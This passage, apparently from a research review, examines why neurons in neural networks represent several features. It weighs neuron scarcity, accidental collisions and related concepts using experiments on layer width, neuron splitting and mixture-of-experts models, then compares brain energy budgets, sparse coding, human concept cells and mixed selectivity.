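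Strongly correlated features may also share a neuron, because one weighted combination of them is often enough. Some correlations are hard for people to notice, so concepts that seem unrelated to a researcher may be correlated in the training data. Chan doubted that this explains the clearest cases in language models, where neurons respond strongly to things that almost certainly have no connection. He had no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and thought superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers observe.

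### Overlap between related concepts

Overlapping directions can also be useful. Prieto and colleagues found that words that often appear together can have overlapping directions, and that this overlap can help a network reconstruct both words. If language models arrange their features similarly, much of the overlap may reflect relationships between concepts rather than a lack of space.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, compared directions in several language models with human associations. They used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, with each person rating only some of them. For each of 32 scales, they chose ten pairs of opposites, subtracted each model's average activations for one word from those for the other, and averaged the ten differences to get a direction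 in the model's residual stream.

The angles between these directions closely matched the correlations in the survey. When people's ratings on two scales were strongly correlated, the model's directions for those scales also tended to overlap strongly. Three dimensions accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variance among the directions in Llama 3.2 3B and more than 33 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B. If the directions had been perpendicular, three dimensions would have accounted for about 9 per cent.

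The overlaps also predicted changes in the models' behaviour. The researchers moved the activations for a word such as "piano" along the beautiful–ugly direction, then asked the models whether the word was more soft or more hard. Moving a word along one direction changed the models' answers on other scales, and changed them more when the directions overlapped more.

Lack of space can't directly explain these overlaps, since the two models have residual streams of width 3,072 and 8,192, which is ample room for 32 perpendicular directions. We also wouldn't expect a model that merely packed its features efficiently to reproduce human associations. But scarcity could still contribute, because each model has to represent many other features in the same space, and the researchers did not test whether changing a model's width changes the overlaps. The overlaps may be weaker in the larger model because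 it has more room, but the two models differ in many other ways.

It is also unclear whether the model uses these 32 directions as features. Suppose a model has perpendicular features for "good", "pretty" and "generous". A direction for beauty might combine "good" and "pretty" equally, and a direction for kindness might combine "good" and "generous" equally. The beauty and kindness directions would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though none of the underlying features overlap. Moving a word towards "beautiful" would also move it towards "kind", as in the experiment.

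Scarcity can make the directions of features overlap, while the relationships between features in the data determine which ones do. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that always occurred together had perpendicular directions when there was enough room, and their directions were closer together only when there was not.

### Changing the width

The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict when a layer gets wider:

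| Reason for sharing or overlap | Expected effect of adding neurons |
|---|---|
| Shortage | Sharing becomes unnecessary once every useful feature can have its own neuron |
| Accidental collisions | Sharing declines gradually and continues well beyond that point |
| Rotated features | Neurons remain polysemantic at any width |
| Related concepts | Some overlap may remain because it is useful |

Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Stevinson and colleagues that fits the first prediction. A small classifier compressed its inputs into a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes to recognise. The directions for different classes overlapped, and an attacker could exploit the overlap to change the classifier's answer with a small, carefully chosen alteration to the input. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the learned directions became perpendicular and all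 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

In this classifier, the lack of dimensions clearly caused the overlap. But the compressed layer was linear, so it had no privileged basis. The accidental collisions that Lecomte and colleagues studied depend on a force that favours individual neurons, so they can't occur in such a layer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the residual stream than about feed-forward neurons, where both causes could operate.

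### More neurons with the same number of parameters

Widening an ordinary layer adds both neurons and parameters, so an improvement could come from either. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by dividing each neuron of a trained network into several smaller ones, each receiving a different part of the original neuron's inputs. The split also created a few extra output weights, so they removed the smallest weights to keep the number of non-zero parameters the same. They then continued training both the original and the divided network.

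The researchers began with a logical task with known correct answers. The input had 32 yes-or-no variables in eight groups of four, and the network had to determine whether all four variables in at least one group were "yes". The researchers divided the original network's eight neurons into 16, either keeping each group's variables together or dividing them at random.

| Network | Neurons | Test accuracy |
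|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 78.7% |
| Divided at random | 16 | 88.7% |
| Divided by group | 16 | 99.4% |

Dividing neurons at random reduces interference because two groups can fully collide only if all eight of their variables reach the same neuron. If each variable has an even chance of going to either half, the probability that all eight go to one particular half is 1/256. The division doubles the number of neurons, so the expected number of such collisions falls by a factor of 128. But random division can also break up the groups the network needs to detect. If each half gets 16 of the 32 variables, a given group stays together only about one time in ten. With eight original neurons, about two fifths of the groups would have no new neuron that receives all four of their variables. This may be why the random division helped less than the division by group.

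The random division is also the fairer test of whether extra neurons help. In the other version, the researchers used their knowledge of the task to choose which connections to keep. This gave the network part of the solution, which it would otherwise have had to learn and store in its weights.

Kong and colleagues attribute the original network's errors to neurons that had to share features. But eight neurons are enough, in principle, to solve this version of the task without sharing. A neuron that computes

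ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3)

is active only when all four variables in its group are 1, and the network needs just one such neuron for each group. The original network instead learned clear patterns for only four of the eight groups. So its low accuracy came partly from a failure of training to find a solution that the network had room for. This looks more like accidental sharing than a strict shortage, and adding neurons may have helped because it made a good solution easier to find.

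Other versions of the experiment had more groups than neurons, so neurons were scarce. With eight original neurons, the benefit of dividing them grew as the researchers added groups, but levelled off beyond about 16. With eight groups, the benefit shrank as the original network got wider. Measured feature capacity also rose after the division, and in the experiments that varied the number of neurons, the increase closely tracked the gain in accuracy. We would expect these results if a shortage of neurons limited the network, although the benefit could also have shrunk with width because wider networks have fewer accidental collisions.

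Kong and colleagues also tested the method on four image classification datasets, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Most of their classifiers took as input activations that an existing vision model, CLIP, had computed from the images. Dividing neurons improved accuracy on all four datasets and doubled it in some comparisons on CIFAR-100. As in the logical task, the gains were largest in narrow networks.

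The researchers didn't know the true features of these images, so they used patterns in the trained weights to estimate which inputs belonged together. Dividing neurons according to these estimates did no better than dividing them at random. The exact assignment may hardly matter, as long as fewer features collide. Another likely explanation, according to Kong and colleagues, is that their method failed to find the true features.

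In one CIFAR-100 result, a network with 32 neurons, each divided into four, was as accurate as an undivided network with about 1.2 times as many parameters. Quadrupling the number of neurons therefore had roughly the same effect as adding 20% more parameters. The number of neurons did limit these networks, but adding a neuron without adding parameters helped much less than adding one that came with its own parameters.

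Networks whose new neurons had overlapping inputs usually performed worse than networks with the same number of new neurons but separate inputs. The experiments therefore show that having more neurons with fewer connections each can reduce interference, but they don't isolate the effect of the number of neurons. The networks were also small, and none were transformers.

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from November 2025, also restrict connections, by keeping most of a model's weights at zero. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) present such limits as evidence that superposition depends on design choices and is not inevitable. They argue that gradient descent packs features together when nothing in the architecture prevents it. But even if a weight-sparse model shares neurons less than a dense one, that wouldn't explain why the dense model shared them,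 because having fewer connections reduces both the ways features can meet in a neuron by accident and the number of parameters available to represent them.

### Mixtures of experts

Mixture-of-experts models offer another test of the economic explanation. Elhage and colleagues predicted that these models have less superposition because dedicated neurons require less computation in them. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* tests this prediction in small compression networks with known features.

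Every network in the main comparison had 20 dimensions in total and 100 equally important features to represent. The dense network used all 20 dimensions on each input. The mixture-of-experts networks divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts and used only four or five dimensions at a time. The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the number of experts rose. The mixture-of-experts networks tended to represent only about as many features as they had dimensions.

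This matches the prediction about superposition but not the reasoning behind it. All the networks had only 20 dimensions for 100 features, so dividing a network into experts didn't relieve the shortage. The networks with experts shared less because they left more features out. The dense network had a lower loss at every level of sparsity, though the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. The experiment mainly shows that experts limit interference, because features in different experts can't interfere with each other.

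A second set of experiments comes closer to what Elhage and colleagues had in mind. The researchers kept the size of each expert fixed, used one expert per input and added more experts, so the network gained storage without using more dimensions for each input. The average loss fell, and features were generally less likely to share dimensions. The networks also represented a less important feature more strongly in conditions where the dense network would have dropped it. We would expect these results if a shortage caused the sharing, but the networks had only two or three features.

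Routing can also help tell features apart. In one example, a network had two features and three experts with one dimension each. The best of three training runs used one expert when only the first feature was active, another when only the second was active and the third when both were. Its loss was 0.025, compared with 0.08 for a run that sent every input to the same expert. The choice of expert showed which features were active, so the expert only had to represent their values. A network with many features could not have a separate expert for every combination. With 100 features and five active at a time, there are about 75 million combinations.

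*The Expert Strikes Back* applies the probing method of Gurnee and colleagues to 12 language models, some dense and some mixture-of-experts. The probes test for 58 concepts, including parts of speech, programming code and the typesetting language LaTeX. For each concept, the researchers kept the result from the best layer of a dense model or the best single expert of a mixture-of-experts model. Probes that used one neuron were often nearly perfect in the mixture-of-experts models but did worse in the dense ones. The gap shrank when probes could use more neurons.

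OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, has about as many total parameters as the dense OLMo-7B but uses only about one billion of them on each token. OLMoE's neurons detected concepts much better, so a larger total number of parameters can't explain the result. Models that used a smaller share of their experts on each token also tended to score higher. For example, Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about one in sixteen, though these models differ in other ways too.

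There are several problems with treating this as a measurement of sharing. A neuron can detect a concept almost perfectly in a test and still respond to many other things, as the neurons for "social security" did. The probes for each expert also used only tokens that the router had sent to it. Suppose a neuron responds to both LaTeX brackets and German words, but the router sends German text elsewhere. The neuron would look monosemantic in the test and behave that way in practice, but only because the router keeps the two features apart. Finally, choosing the best of many experts gives mixture-of-experts models more chances to produce a good score.

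The study also found that whole experts can have narrow roles. One in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to Iranian provinces, counties and districts, and another in OLMoE-1B-7B promotes tokens that close LaTeX expressions. If rare subjects can have entire experts, the pressure to share must be weaker than in a dense model. But the researchers based each description on the 20 texts in which the expert had the largest effect, and Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the strongest examples for random directions showed recognisable patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. The descriptions did pass a further test on 30 experts in OLMoE-1B-7B. In most cases, an expert was among the main contributors to the predicted word on prompts written to match its description, and the router did not select it for 80 per cent of prompts written for other experts.

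Shi and colleagues found no direct empirical test of the prediction about mixture-of-experts models. The probing study comes close, but it measures how well single neurons detect chosen concepts, not how much features overlap or how many features the model represents. A more direct test would train models on the same data with the same computation per token, increasing only the number of experts.

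### Separating the causes in a trained model

There is good evidence that both shortage and accident can produce shared neurons in small networks. But according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model. Lecomte and colleagues ask whether the final weights even contain enough information to tell the causes apart, or whether we would have to follow the model through training.

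Training the same model several times from different random weights would help tell these causes apart. Accidental collisions should involve different features each time, while related concepts should overlap in every run. But a shortage of neurons could also produce different pairings in each run, since many arrangements may be equally good. Researchers would therefore have to vary the width too, and follow the same features across all the models. If most sharing disappeared soon after the number of neurons passed the number of useful features, shortage would be the likely cause, whereas a slow decline would suggest accidental collisions. This test requires an estimate of the number of useful features, which nobody has for a language model.

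## What does it cost a brain to represent something?

If networks share neurons because neurons are scarce, the amount of sharing should depend on the resources each neuron uses. Brains are a useful comparison because a nerve cell uses far more energy when it fires than when it is silent, whereas a dense artificial network does the same arithmetic for every neuron on every input. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy. *The restless brain* notes that changes in mental activity often add less than 5 per cent to the brain's energy use, so the brain can't draw on much more energy when it has more to represent.

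### Counting ions

A resting nerve cell pumps out sodium ions to maintain a voltage across its membrane, called the resting potential. When the cell fires, an electrical pulse called a spike travels along its axon, the fibre that carries signals to other cells. At a synapse, where the axon meets another cell, the spike may release a packet of chemical transmitter, which opens channels in the receiving cell. Sodium enters the firing cell during the spike and the receiving cell through these channels, and both cells have to pump it out again. The pumps use one molecule of ATP, which supplies energy inside cells, for every three sodium ions, so we can calculate the energy used from the number of ions pumped.

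Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, made this calculation for an average neuron in the cortex of a rat or mouse. It has about 4 centimetres of thin axon in the grey matter. They calculated from the cell's surface area and the change in voltage that a spike needs at least 2.88 × 10⁸ sodium ions. They multiplied this by four, because potassium flows out while sodium is still flowing in, and divided by three to get 3.84 × 10⁸ molecules of ATP. The axon also has about 8,000 release sites, and they assumed that a quarter of these release a packet of neurotransmitter on each spike. Each packet requires 1.64 × 10⁵ molecules of ATP, so the synapses add 3.28 × 10⁸.

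A spike therefore uses about 7.1 × 10⁸ molecules of ATP. Maintaining the resting potentials of the neuron and one supporting glial cell uses 4.4 × 10⁸ molecules per second. If neurons fire four times a second on average, the total is 30 micromoles of ATP per gram of cortex per minute. Measured consumption is between 33 and 50 micromoles, including some used for tasks other than signalling. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because four spikes a second was the highest of the average rates that Attwell and Laughlin found for rats, and published values for the current through a synapse, an important quantity, differed by more than a factor of ten.

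*Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) made the largest correction since then. It replaced the factor of four, which came from measurements on the squid giant axon, with 1.24, a value measured in mammalian cortical neurons. This lowers the share of signalling energy used by spikes from 47 to 21 per cent and raises the share used by currents in receiving cells from 34 to 50 per cent. With this correction, one spike and its effects at synapses use almost exactly as much energy as one second of rest. A later review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, also concludes that the early budgets overestimated the energy used by spikes, but adds that they may have underestimated the energy used to recycle transmitter packets.

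### How many neurons can fire strongly at once

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled the rodent figures up to the human cortex, where an average neuron has about 10 centimetres of axon and 17,500 synapses. A human spike then costs 2.4 × 10⁹ molecules of ATP, 3.3 times as much as a rat's. He worked out how many such spikes the cortex can sustain:

1. Measurements of glucose consumption imply that the human cortex uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP per minute.
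2. About half of this, 1.7 × 10²¹, drives the ion pumps.
3. Resting potentials take about 1.3 × 10²¹, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for pumping out the ions that spikes let in.
4. Spread over 19 billion neurons, this is enough for 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or one spike every six seconds.

Lennie counted ten spikes in a fifth of a second, or 50 per second, as a strong signal. The cortex therefore has enough energy for only one neuron in 312 to signal strongly at a time, even if all the others are silent.

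The third step subtracts one large number from another, so small errors in either can change the result greatly. If the pumps take 40 per cent of the energy instead of 50, the sustainable rate falls to 0.02 spikes per second, and if they take 60 per cent, it rises to 0.30. When Lennie changed several assumptions together to allow more spikes, he got 0.94, or one strongly active neuron in 53. The correction by Howarth and colleagues has a smaller effect, raising Lennie's rate to about 0.22 and the share of strongly active neurons to one in 230. The share is very uncertain, but all these estimates are at or below about 2 per cent.

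Individual regions can be more active than the average. Glucose consumption in the visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering scene. Lennie estimated from this increase that between one in 63 and one in 25 neurons there are strongly active at a time.

### The most economical firing rate

These budgets limit how often neurons can fire, but they don't tell us how often they should. Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, looked for the rate that conveys the most information for the energy it uses. In the simplest version, time comes in short steps, and in each step a neuron either fires, with probability p, or stays silent. Silence costs 1 unit of energy and firing costs r units. Per step, the neuron then conveys

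−p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

and uses, on average,

(1 − p) + rp units of energy.

Information alone is greatest at p = 1/2. But if firing is expensive, lowering p from one half saves a lot of energy and at first loses very little information. At the best value of p, a small further change would alter information and energy in the same proportion. Setting the derivative of their ratio to zero and cancelling terms leaves

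p = (1 − p)^r.

Taking logarithms of both sides of the condition shows that a spike, being rarer, conveys r times as much information as a silence, in proportion to the energy it uses.

| Cost of firing (r) | Best p | Bits per neuron | Neurons needed for 100 bits | Energy for 100 bits | Energy for 100 bits if p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.65 | 155 | 385 | 550 |
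| 100 | 0.033 | 0.21 | 474 | 2,040 | 5,050 |

The fourth column shows why having more neurons is better when silent ones use little energy. When a firing neuron uses 100 times as much energy as a silent one, 474 mostly silent neurons convey the same information as 100 frequently firing ones, with 40 per cent of the energy. *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* makes the more general point that the codes with the greatest capacity are usually not the best when energy use matters.

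The calculation assumes that neurons fire independently and without noise, and that the receiving cells can use all the information in the pattern. It also assumes that information per unit of energy is the right thing to maximise. An animal that has to react to a predator may do better with a faster or more reliable code, even if it uses more energy.

The best share of active neurons also depends on what we include in a silent neuron's energy use. By Lennie's figures, ten spikes in a fifth of a second take over 100 times as much energy as maintaining the resting potential for that long, so about 3 per cent of neurons should be active. But the cortex uses as much energy on other upkeep as on its ion pumps, and silent neurons need that upkeep too. With it included, a silent neuron and its share of glial cells use about 2.7 × 10⁹ molecules of ATP per second, slightly more than one spike takes.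 A strongly active neuron then uses only about 46 times as much energy as a silent one, and the best share of active neurons rises to about 6 per cent.

Both shares are well above one in 312, but the optimum applies to a group of neurons that is in use, while Lennie's limit is an average over the whole cortex. He calculated that if 3 per cent of the neurons in active regions fired strongly, less than a tenth of the cortex could be active at once.

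### Sparse codes and shared neurons

A sparse code has many units, only a few of which are active at a time. The best-known example in neuroscience is a model that Bruno Olshausen and David Field published in 1996. It learned a set of patterns and rebuilt small patches of natural images by combining a few of them at a time. Most of the patterns were edges at particular positions and angles, much like those that neurons in the visual cortex respond to. Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to the activations of artificial networks. Olshausen and Field were mainly interested in how well a sparse code suits natural images, but the energy budgets give a second reason for a brain to use one.

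A sparse code can still share neurons. Attwell and Laughlin compared ways of representing 100 conditions, only one of which occurs at a time. With a dedicated neuron for each condition, 100 neurons are needed and one is active. If each condition activates a pair of neurons, 15 are enough, because 15 neurons form 105 pairs. Suppose that every neuron costs 1 unit at rest, and that activity adds 1.6 units for each spike per second, as in their original budget. The total energy use is then:

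| Active neurons per condition | Neurons needed | Energy at 0.62 spikes/s | Energy at 4 spikes/s | Energy at 40 spikes/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 106 | 164 |
| 2 | 15 | 17 | 28 | 143 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 29 | 202 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 35 | 265 |

At four spikes per second, representing each condition with a pair of neurons takes about a quarter as much energy as using dedicated neurons, because it avoids maintaining 85 neurons that would nearly always be silent. At higher rates, the active neurons account for more of the energy use, so the advantage shrinks. Attwell and Laughlin found that dedicated neurons use the least energy above about 60 spikes per second for 100 conditions, and above about 600 for 1,000 conditions.

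Spikes use more energy in the human cortex, which shifts the balance towards dedicated neurons. With Lennie's energy figures for spikes and resting potentials, and active neurons firing 50 times a second, representing 100 conditions would take 203 units with 100 dedicated neurons and 220 with 15 shared ones. For 1,000 conditions, however, sharing uses much less energy, at 251 units for 46 shared neurons against 1,103 for 1,000 dedicated ones. Because each silent neuron uses little energy, a brain can sustain more neurons than a dense code needs, but a thousand silent neurons together still use a lot.

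This comparison favours sharing because it allows only one condition at a time. If two could occur together, the brain would need more neurons to avoid the superposition catastrophe as well, so sharing would save fewer neurons.

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, shows how much energy silent neurons can use when there are enough of them. It has 274 tiny granule cells for every Purkinje cell, the large type of cell that carries the output of the cerebellar cortex. Howarth and colleagues estimate that a granule cell uses only one sixty-second as much energy as a Purkinje cell. Yet granule cells together account for 67 per cent of the signalling energy there, and each one uses 71 per cent of its energy to maintain its resting potential.

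### Coding with less food

If energy limits how precisely a brain represents things, an animal with less food might represent them less precisely. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki et al., 2022) tested this in the visual cortex of male mice. The researchers restricted one group's food until the mice had lost 15 per cent of their weight, which took two to three weeks, and let the other group eat freely. All the mice ate their fill shortly before the recordings, so the researchers could separate the effects of long-term restriction from those of hunger.

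In the food-restricted mice, the excitatory currents at synapses were 29 per cent smaller while the animals watched a film of natural scenes, so pumping the sodium back out took 29 per cent less ATP. A fluorescent sensor confirmed that the cells used ATP more slowly. The neurons still fired as often as before, because their resting voltage had moved closer to the firing threshold and their membranes had become more sensitive to small currents.

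These changes also made the neurons more likely to fire in response to random fluctuations. Neurons in the visual cortex typically respond best to edges at a particular angle, and the range of angles that activated them became 32 per cent broader. The mice were also worse at telling similar images apart. Injections of leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, restored the precision. This suggests that the brain was responding to a signal about the body's energy reserves, not simply running out of fuel.

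The experiment is good evidence that the precision of a code can depend on the energy supply. It is weaker evidence about whether neurons share capacity between concepts, since a broadly tuned neuron responds to more angles, not to unrelated concepts. The neurons saved energy at their synapses rather than by firing fewer spikes, so the experiment doesn't test Levy and Baxter's optimum. The effect may not hold for all mice, since a follow-up paper, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, reports that it depends on sex.

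### Wiring, volume and upkeep

A brain can't add neurons freely, even if they hardly ever fire, because each one needs wiring and space. According to Lennie's figures, a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 40,000 neurons, 4 kilometres of axon and 400 metres of dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Given their average diameters, axons fill about 28 per cent of the volume and dendrites about 25 per cent. *Making BREAD* notes that white matter, the long-distance wiring, makes up about half the human brain. If every neuron had to connect to a fixed share of the others, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the number of connections. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* argues that brains probably have to give up some computational power to limit their size and the biochemical resources they use.

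Sending signals over this wiring also takes a lot of energy. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimated that the cortex uses about 0.1 watts of ATP for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The split depends on their definition of computation, which excludes the energy used for spikes.

The remaining upkeep is not well understood. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, blocked one process at a time in brain slices from young rats and measured how much oxygen consumption fell. Continually rebuilding the cell's internal skeleton and making lipids used the most energy, while making proteins used little.

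Across species, a brain's total energy use seems to depend mainly on its number of neurons. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 per cent. A brain with twice as many neurons therefore needs roughly twice as much energy. If Lennie is right that a spike uses more energy in humans than in rats, similar energy use per neuron implies that human neurons fire less often than rat neurons.

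### Comparing the costs

The difference between the two kinds of network is easiest to see for a single neuron:

| | Human cortical neuron (ATP molecules per second) | Neuron in Llama-3.1-8B (operations per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 24,576 |
| Strongly active | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 24,576 |

Counting operations underestimates the energy needed to run an artificial neuron, because the hardware also has to fetch the neuron's weights. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. A dense network has to fetch the weights of silent neurons too, so it saves none of this energy when neurons are silent. A brain does save energy when neurons are silent, so in this respect it is more like a network with conditional computation.

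Upkeep and activity can favour different codes for the same concept. Suppose a brain could represent a concept either with a dedicated neuron or with a pattern of five neurons, each of which also helps represent 49 other concepts. If the upkeep of one neuron is 1 unit, strong activity adds about 45. The dedicated neuron then requires 1 + 45f units, where f is the fraction of the time that the concept is present. The shared pattern requires only 5/50 = 0.1 units of upkeep, but it activates five neurons whenever the concept is present, so its total is 0.1 + 225f.

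The two options use equal energy when f is 0.005, meaning that the concept is present 0.5 per cent of the time. A dedicated neuron uses less energy if the concept is more common than that, and shared neurons use less if it is rarer. The threshold depends on the numbers chosen here, and it would be higher if the five neurons could fire less strongly than the dedicated one. Interference would be a disadvantage of sharing at any frequency. In a dense artificial network, activity adds no compute, so the shared pattern would need a tenth as much compute as the dedicated neuron however common the concept was.

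## Do brains share neurons among concepts?

The energy budgets suggest that a brain would benefit from sharing neurons among concepts when the concepts are rare, but only recordings can show whether brains do this. The most relevant recordings come from people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes place fine wires in their brains to find where seizures begin, and the same wires can record single neurons while the patients look at pictures or listen to speech.

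### Concept cells

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients for *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. The wires were in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made a neuron fire, and in a later session showed three to eight views of each person or thing in those pictures. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each. The researchers counted a response only if the neuron's firing exceeded its usual level by five standard deviations.

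Over 21 sessions, the researchers recorded 993 units. A unit was either a single neuron or a multi-unit, meaning several neurons whose signals they couldn't separate. Only 132 units responded to any picture, and these responded on average to 2.8 per cent of the pictures. Of the 132, 51 responded to different views of a particular person, building, animal or object. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells.

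One cell fired at all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but not at pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired at photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. A multi-unit fired at both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The firing seems to depend on what the patient recognises rather than on what the picture looks like.

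Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. Six of the eight were multi-units, so their two responses may have come from two different neurons rather than from one shared neuron.

### How many things one cell responds to

A session with 90 pictures tests a tiny part of what a patient knows, so a cell that responds only to Jennifer Aniston among those pictures may also respond to many things the patient wasn't shown.

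*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) analysed 34 recording sessions, with an average of 88 pictures and 42 units per session, and found an average of 7.9 responsive units per session. If a patient could recognise 20,000 things and each neuron responded to exactly one of them, the chance that a given neuron would respond to any of 88 pictures of different things would be 88 in 20,000, or 0.44 per cent. With 42 units recorded per session, researchers would then find a responsive unit only about once in five sessions.

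They used these data to estimate a, the share of all the things a person can recognise that make a given neuron respond. If every value of a is equally likely beforehand, and a neuron responds to r of S pictures, then the probability of each value afterwards is proportional to

a^r (1 − a)^(S − r).

If a neuron responds to one of 100 pictures, the most likely share of all objects it responds to is 1 per cent. Waydo and colleagues extended the formula to many neurons recorded together, and their mean estimate across sessions was 0.54 per cent. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

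The estimate may be too low because some silent units may have had nothing to do with recognising objects. Leaving out half of the silent units raises the mean to 0.9 per cent. It could also be too high, because most neurons near a wire never fire during a session and so aren't counted, and because the researchers chose pictures that patients knew well. Waydo and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound. They also assume that a is the same for all neurons. If it were 0.54 per cent for every neuron, a typical session should have 15.9 responsive units, twice as many as they found. Neurons therefore probably differ, with some responding to many things and others to very few.

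Other recordings also make dedicated neurons look unlikely. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, 25 patients saw 100 pictures of objects from ten categories, and 785 of 4,917 units responded to at least one picture. If each neuron responded to only one of 20,000 things, we would expect about 25 units to respond.

Jeffrey Bowers, who also worked on the memory networks that developed selective units, argued in 2009 that such results are compatible with "grandmother cells", each dedicated to one person or thing. He pointed out that a neuron can respond to something without representing it. In a model of reading with one unit per word, the unit for "dog" may become slightly active for "log", but it still stands for "dog". *An extension of the localist representation theory* applies this reasoning to a neuron that responded to pictures of Oprah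 Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. Bowers also argued that a brain might dedicate many neurons to each familiar thing, which would make those neurons easier to find.

*The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the idea, replies that showing that grandmother cells are possible is a weak reason to believe in them. The redundancy argument also has to explain why 7.9 of 42 units responded in the recordings. It would require the 88 pictures in a session to account for 19 per cent of the neurons within reach of the wires. Familiar faces may well have more neurons than obscure ones, but 19 per cent is a large share for 88 pictures.

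The argument about weak responses is harder to dismiss, because when a concept cell responds to several things, they are often related. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* shows a hippocampal neuron that responded to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!* It also reports that neurons can begin responding to a second picture within hours if researchers pair it with a picture that already triggers a response. A neuron like this connects related concepts rather than saving room by packing unrelated ones together, which is what the economic explanation proposes.

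There is also little sign of a neuron shortage in these numbers. Waydo and colleagues assume that the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons. Dividing them equally among 30,000 objects would give each object about 33,000 dedicated neurons. They estimate that a typical object instead activates about five million. The region may have to store far more than objects, including memories of particular events, but the number of recognisable objects alone doesn't make sharing neurons necessary.

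### Mixed selectivity

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, often respond to combinations of what an animal sees and what it is trying to do. Rigotti and colleagues named this property mixed selectivity in 2013. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* stresses that the benefits of mixed selectivity come from combining these signals nonlinearly.

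Suppose one neuron's activity, a, is 1 when an animal sees a face and 0 otherwise, and another's, b, is 1 when the animal's task is to remember the picture and 0 otherwise. The four possible conditions are then the corners of a square. A readout that computes a weighted sum and applies a cutoff splits the square along a straight line, so it can divide the corners into two groups in 14 of the 16 possible ways. The remaining two ways group the corners where exactly one of a and b is 1 against the other two corners, and no straight line separates those groups.

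A third neuron that computes a + b wouldn't help, since the readout could already calculate this sum. But suppose that the third neuron's activity is

c = ReLU(a + b − 1),

which is 1 only when both are present. This lifts one corner out of the plane, so the conditions now occupy three dimensions, and all 16 divisions become possible. For example, a + b − 2c is 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise.

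Rigotti and colleagues used the same relationship in reverse to measure the dimension of prefrontal activity. Monkeys saw two of four objects in succession and had to remember both and their order, in one of two tasks. The 12 possible ordered pairs and two tasks made 24 conditions. The researchers counted how many ways of dividing these conditions into two groups a linear readout could learn from the recorded neurons. As *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains, this number grows exponentially with the dimension, so the researchers could infer the dimension from the count. It was high when the monkeys answered correctly and fell sharply when they made mistakes. This links the dimension to behaviour but doesn't prove that a lower dimension caused the mistakes.

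This kind of mixing doesn't require a shortage of neurons, so a neuron that responds to unrelated aspects of a task is not evidence of one. The example uses three neurons for two variables because the mixed neuron, c, adds a dimension. Superposition instead fits more features into a space than the space has dimensions. A brain with unlimited neurons would still benefit from neurons like c if it had to learn new rules quickly with simple readouts.

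Capacity may still be one reason brains share neurons among concepts. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* points out that if the prefrontal cortex can hold any sensory feature in short-term memory, doing so with dedicated neurons might require it to duplicate the codes of all the sensory areas, and that mixed selectivity could avoid this. This is a reason sharing would be useful, not a measurement of the prefrontal cortex's capacity.

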